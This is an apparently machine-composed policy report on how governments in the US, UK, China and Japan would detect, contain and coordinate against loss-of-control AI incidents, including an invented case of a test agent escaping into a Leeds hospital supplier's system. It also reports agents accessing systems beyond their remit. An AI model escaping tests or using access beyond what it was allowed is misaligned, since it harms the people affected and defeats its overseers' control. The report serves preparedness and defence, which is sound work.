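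The restrictions could easily do more harm than the incident. If digital networks stay down for days, shops, factories and ports can't order or track goods, and Gruetzemacher expects severe shortages. Losing electricity is worse, because it stops water pumps, refrigerators and medical equipment. He thinks Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people. He would judge a recovery partly by its speed and by whether lawful government survives and people can still change course afterwards. For example, a recovery would fail the second test if an emergency committee restored electricity in a week but then kept its emergency authority.

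He therefore wants governments to prepare for the side effects of their own response, starting with reserves of food, medicines and backup power. These reserves would also affect the decision during the crisis, because if they halve the damage that a shutdown does, officials need only half as much confidence to order one.

Measures with worldwide reach look even less attractive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice. Detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics would have uncertain effects on the AI, could start a nuclear war, and would wreck infrastructure that people need to survive. Shutting down the internet would stop essential services, and the shutdown probably wouldn't be complete because the network has so many routes and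 owners. Specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue system are speculative and might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, that countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his findings are a reason to use those early, while they can still work.

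### The proposals side by side

| | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A powerful system becomes able to escape human control | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results | Damage above about $1.4 billion that is hard or impossible to contain | Systems outside anyone's control; regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
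| Detection | Staff interviews, a hotline, resident inspectors | Shared criteria, better benchmarks, tracking of computing power | Monitoring by people and AI | Out of scope |
| Verification | Inspectors with privileged access | More reliable tests | Testing before deployment | Out of scope, but required for Class 2 |
| Decision-maker | A new unit alerts national security advisers; agencies' roles still to be settled | Developers, under their own escalation protocols | Deployers and policymakers, before deployment | More senior officials at each step; no offices named |
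| Containment | Plans with preset triggers; protection of weights | Rapid, flexible measures that developers prepare | Limits on use, tools and permissions | Three classes, automatic or staged |
| Recovery | Not among the ten recommendations | Not among the main recommendations | Not covered | Covered in outline |
| Evidence offered | Invented scenarios | Warning signs in models; gaps in companies' frameworks | 12 detailed scenarios from 130 works | Comparisons with markets, grids, reactors and nuclear strategy |

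A government could combine much of what these four proposals recommend, but nobody has yet done so. Wasil's hotline and inspectors would supply the warnings that Gruetzemacher's measures need, and the limits that Stix and colleagues recommend would make those measures less likely to be necessary. The largest gap is in the decision-maker row, since an official could read all four proposals without learning which decision-maker to call.

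The evidence is thin, and the proposals are less independent than they look. Boudreaux and Vermeer worked on both RAND's exercise and its outline for getting started, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. The exercise is the closest thing to a test, but its designers chose a scenario in which an AI system was to blame. It shows what officials would lack in that situation, but not how likely the situation is.

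### Is it worth planning for something that may never happen?

Sceptics object that these plans rest on speculation. No AI system has caused a disaster of this kind, and more than two-thirds of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues found were too vague for anyone to estimate their cost. Planning for rogue AI also takes officials' limited time away from threats such as ransomware in hospitals. Stix and colleagues themselves fear that loose definitions will lead people to "cry wolf" over small failures and ignore later warnings.

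*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that 24 American experts, questioned over three rounds, had limited optimism about the feasibility of 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts answered in early 2025, before AI agents broke into systems on the scale seen in July 2026, so some might answer differently now.

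The summer's events only partly weaken the sceptics' case, because developers were able to stop their agents once they tried. In a true loss of control, stopping them would be impossible or extremely expensive.

The usual reply is that planners prepare for many things they can't predict. Wasil and colleagues cite terrorism and pandemics, and argue that a threat only needs to be plausible to deserve a plan. CNAS (2025) treats the uncertainty as a reason to inform policymakers and respond quickly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience whether or not a system ever goes rogue, because many kinds of damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life.

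The reply is strongest for preparations that take little time or money, or that have other uses. RAND's exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from participants. A list of who can isolate which data centre would also help against an ordinary hacker. Reserves of food, medicine and backup power are expensive, but they would also help after an earthquake or a storm, so AI risk need not be the only reason to pay for them.

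The case for preparing is weakest for the most drastic measures. A standing procedure for shutting down a national power grid has few other uses, and a false alarm or a dishonest official could trigger it and cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A government that doubts the scenarios can reasonably leave that procedure until last. It has much less excuse for failing to plan how a hospital would operate for three days without its cloud provider.

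## How would governments outside the United States respond, and how would countries work together?

*Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who complained that the case took months to detect and disclose. Australian officials could secure their portal, but OpenAI, an American company, had the transcripts and the ability to shut the agent down.

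Few countries have a frontier AI developer of their own, so most would be in Australia's position of having to plan for harm that starts in places where their laws don't apply.

### Britain's October package

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a set of measures on 12 October 2026, a short part of which covers incident response. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations under cyberattack, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government expects that a major incident of this kind "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies it is used to. Muncaster adds that the work also covers containment, and that the culture and digital department, DCMS, is a partner in it.

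| Work | Who leads | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to respond to and contain agent incidents | DCMS, NCSC and AISI | None given |
| Using frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | The AI, cyber and security ministers | "Urgent"; none given |
| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No lead named | None given; the bill was still before Parliament on 30 November |
| National Cyber Action Plan | No lead named | 9 December 2026 |
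| "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI safety | The prime minister | During Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

Only the defensive work has produced results so far. Two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

The bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In October the Cabinet Office promised only to "explore" strengthening it against loss of control and to examine how organisations could report near-misses. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The office announced one amendment, a commitment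 to review whether the rules should cover government services. An attack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

As the office describes it, the 24-hour rule covers attacks on essential services, so it would not clearly oblige a developer to tell Britain that its agent had escaped. According to written evidence that the UK Parliament published on the bill, existing incident frameworks also don't adequately capture how autonomous systems fail inside critical infrastructure. For example, an AI system at a waterworks might slowly raise a chemical dose because a sensor is dirty, and the operator might see no reason to report it because there was no attack.

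Others want a power to stop the system. In an opinion piece for PoliticsHome, the proposer of a "kill-switch" amendment urged the House of Lords to take it up. Baker, who was more concerned with detection, argued that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless organisations can see what their agents are doing in real time. The Medicare case supports her argument.

### Who would take charge in London?

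The UK has a lead department for most types of emergency under *The Amber Book*, the government's guide to managing crises. For catastrophic risks, the Cabinet Office has also written internal plans with rough thresholds for taking over the response itself, according to the government's update on its reply to the COVID-19 inquiry.

This system doesn't cover AI in one place. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February that the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a medium- or long-term challenge. Loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate register kept by the technology department (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Asked in March how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, Narayan described AISI's research but named no coordinating mechanism (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Burnham scrapped the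 technology department in July, and a former lawmaker warned that this left the cyber bill "rudderless" (Howse, 2026).

Burnham has since created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could decide which department leads, but someone more junior still needs authority to act before ministers can meet, and it is unconfirmed who that would be.

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, judged that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a ...", according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The centre wanted an AI bill that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during an emergency. It also wanted regular tests of the national response, with the leading companies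 taking part.

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that, without a reporting system, officials would miss failures in the government's own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. Longterm Wiki's *AI* lists two publications by the centre from February 2026, one on how the government can manage the risk of loss of control and the other on a prototype "observatory" for detecting real control incidents.

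The October package follows the centre's advice on reporting, but it contains no emergency power over AI companies and announces no exercise. Ministers have a general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary emergency regulations. They could plausibly use it to close a data centre in Britain, but not one in California. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a review of the Act, and the review would be a good time to decide how the Act applies to AI.

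Partial preparation may help less with loss of control than with other emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rated 13 response capabilities against a library of scenarios and found that loss-of-control scenarios need up to 12 of them at once, with no substitutes. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. Existing institutions can handle part of a cyber or biological emergency, but the paper found that responding to loss of control depends much more on capabilities that a government can't improvise. The figure of 12 is less precise than it looks because the ratings are judgements about invented scenarios, and the full requirement may well be higher because only 13 of the paper's 65 capabilities had been rated.

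### China's four phases

China has added AI to its general emergency system. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials have turned this into guidance and suggests next steps.

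In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, applied the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law to generative AI. Authorities already use these phases for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. The committee's guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Neither NIST nor the British government has published a severity scale for AI incidents.

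| Phase | What TC260's guidelines ask of providers | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before an emergency | A published policy that names dangerous capabilities, a threshold for each, and the safeguards that apply beyond it |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automated checks on what goes into and comes out of the model | Tests for dangerous capabilities at set intervals |
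| Response and rescue | Act quickly once they identify an emergency | Little; their proposal is mainly about the earlier phases |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Little, for the same reason |

The right-hand column is a recommendation from researchers, most of them at Chinese universities, and not government policy. They want regulators to make such policies compulsory for frontier developers. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so a Chinese official who urgently needs to know how to stop an agent would get more help from TC260.

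In China, providers of public chatbots must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, but Zhang and colleagues find that these measures mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. The guidelines apply to companies that provide a service, and an unreleased model under test, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, may not count as a service.

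Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 that covers loss of control as well as cyber and biological threats. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for extra protection, and crossing a "red line" can halt a model's development or release. The framework is meant as an example, and each developer can decide whether to use it.

### Japan's advisory approach

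Japan relies more on advice. Its AI Safety Institute, a government body with no power to punish companies, has an approach book for organisations on responding to AI incidents. The country's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate cases in which AI harmed people's rights and advise those responsible, but it sets no fines. Advice could work well with a Japanese company that cares about its standing with officials, but a foreign developer has less reason to follow it.

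The institute is in touch with its American counterparts. NIST listed Nimura Kazuaki, the institute's chief researcher, as a speaker at its May workshop on incident management.

### Cancelled deliveries in Leeds

The following case is invented. A Californian developer is testing an agent on servers it rents in Osaka. The agent leaves the test, enters the stock system of a company in Leeds that supplies British hospitals, and starts cancelling deliveries of dialysis tubing. In Leeds it is 3 am on a Sunday in January, while it is noon in Osaka and 7 pm on Saturday in California. The night manager in Leeds can see only that an unknown user has logged in from a cloud company's IP address.

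**Who is told?** The supplier can call the NCSC, which can contact JPCERT/CC, the coordinator of incident response in Japan. National response teams already know one another through a global association called FIRST. JPCERT/CC can then contact the cloud company, which knows who rents the servers and can call the developer. If each of these four calls takes 45 minutes on a weekend, the developer hears at 6 am Leeds time. The supplier may do better to write directly to the cloud company's abuse-reporting address. If the developer notices first, the October federal practices encourage it to contact the supplier, but they are voluntary.

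British police can't search a server in Osaka, but they can ask Japan to preserve the server's records for at least 60 days. Britain, Japan and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members each keep a police contact point open day and night for requests like this. Getting the records usually requires a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months.

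The transcripts are probably in California, so the police need a second request. An agreement in force since 2022 lets British police demand some data directly from American companies, but it bars orders that target American citizens or corporations, and the developer is an American corporation. These channels are also meant for investigating crimes. If nobody told the agent to enter the system, there may not have been a crime, and the police may need the transcripts to find that out. In practice, Britain would depend on the developer handing them over voluntarily.

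**Who may stop the agent?** The companies can act much faster than the governments.

| | What it can do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Disconnect its stock system | Hospitals can't place orders either |
| The cloud company | Suspend the developer's servers | It may destroy evidence, and copies may be running elsewhere |
| The developer | Stop every run of the model | It has to know what its agent is doing |
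| The British government | Ask | It has no authority over servers in Osaka or a company in California |
| The Japanese government | Ask, investigate and advise | Its AI law has no clear power to order a shutdown |
| The US government | Ask, or adapt an older law | No federal statute expressly gives it the power |

If the servers were in Dublin, the European Commission might become involved, but its procedures take weeks. If the developer were Chinese, police cooperation would be weaker because China isn't a member of the Budapest Convention. The response teams would still have a way to talk, because China's national team (CNCERT) and Japan's JPCERT/CC both belong to an Asia-Pacific group that holds a cyber drill every year.

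The supplier in Leeds should disconnect its system and take orders by phone, because every other option depends on someone in another country answering quickly.

### Contact points, scales and exercises

The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on AI, all lack a coherent way to coordinate a response across borders. The Leeds case supports this argument, because all the channels in it come from cybersecurity and policing.

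Microsoft proposes that countries prepare together for severe incidents with compatible categories and common fields for incident reports, a contact point in each government, secure channels for notification and response, and cross-border exercises. The channels would build on existing arrangements, which is sensible because responders might call the numbers they already know instead of a new AI hotline. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on minimum checks of who rents large amounts of computing power or gets access to high-risk capabilities. In the Leeds case, such checks would help the cloud company identify the developer even if the developer had rented the servers through a reseller.

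Much of this already exists for cyberattacks. The table shows how little is known to exist for AI.

| Proposal | What exists | Rehearsed for an AI incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contact points | A UN directory for serious cyber incidents, open since 2024; the Budapest Convention's police network | Unconfirmed; the UN sends its contacts test messages |
| Hotlines | Lines between some leaders and armed forces | Unconfirmed |
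| Shared severity scale | None for AI; China has a national one | No |
| Common report form | A reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Joint exercises | Yearly cyber drills in Europe and the Asia-Pacific; joint model tests by government AI institutes | Model testing yes; response unconfirmed |

The institutes' joint tests are useful because staff in several countries learn to measure a model in the same way, but they don't rehearse the conditions of a real incident, such as harm to a victim, work through the night or a company that refuses to answer. The American exercises of 2024 did rehearse a response, and CISA's partnership includes foreign governments, but the exercises' published aims concerned sharing between companies and the US government. An exercise on the Leeds case would need only a few people from each country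 and an afternoon, and it would show whether the NCSC has a working phone number for the developer.

A shared severity scale would help officials in other countries decide at once whether to alert a minister. Nuclear safety has had a scale from 0 to 7 since 1990. Its weakness is that countries rate their own accidents, often before they know much. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. Countries using an AI scale should therefore treat the first rating as provisional. They could also base that rating on facts that are visible early, such as whether the AI agent is still active and how many organisations it has reached.

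### Would rivals tell each other?

The main objection to this kind of cooperation is that governments won't share the most important information. A warning about an escaped agent may reveal an unrepaired flaw, a secret capability or an embarrassing mistake, and a rival could exploit any of them. The United States and China each treat AI as a source of national power, and an official in either country might reasonably prefer to say nothing and hope the damage stays small.

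Governments sometimes withhold access to advanced AI even from allies. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest models, and that AISI had only resumed its tests by October. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) cites a Commons committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI. Without access, British officials would know less about a model if one of its agents turned up in a hospital's network. However, the US did brief Britain on the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

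Supporters of cooperation reply that countries have managed it in earlier crises. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points to WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017, including many in British hospitals. Technical experts in different countries dealt with one another directly, outside national politics and normal diplomacy. This is a good precedent for the Leeds case, where engineers mostly need to exchange addresses and times.

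The same institute also mentions COVID-19, when many states centralised communication between scientists and governments. The pandemic is a much weaker precedent for sharing information between rivals. International health rules require every country to keep a contact point open at all times and to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But the World Health Organization learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on the city health commission's website. Military hotlines have a similar weakness. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

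These failures are a reason to ask less of a first warning between governments. Like a developer's first notice to a regulator, it can leave out the explanation. "An agent from our country is in your hospital supplier's system, using these two addresses, and we haven't stopped it yet" would be enough for the supplier to act, and would give a rival little it could use. A fuller explanation could follow through a trusted third party, or not be given at all.

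Britain hopes to make more progress through the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to commit developers to reporting incidents quickly and to ensuring that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Narayan (2026) conceded in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that no country can meet these challenges alone, partly because developers distribute capable models openly. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China.

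Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. This happened with nuclear power. In September 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union had at first kept from its neighbours. Negotiators moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on the subject. Officials who expect to need an AI agreement quickly could draft a form now for notifying other countries of AI incidents, and ask the response teams in Britain, China, Japan and the United States to test it in their next drill.
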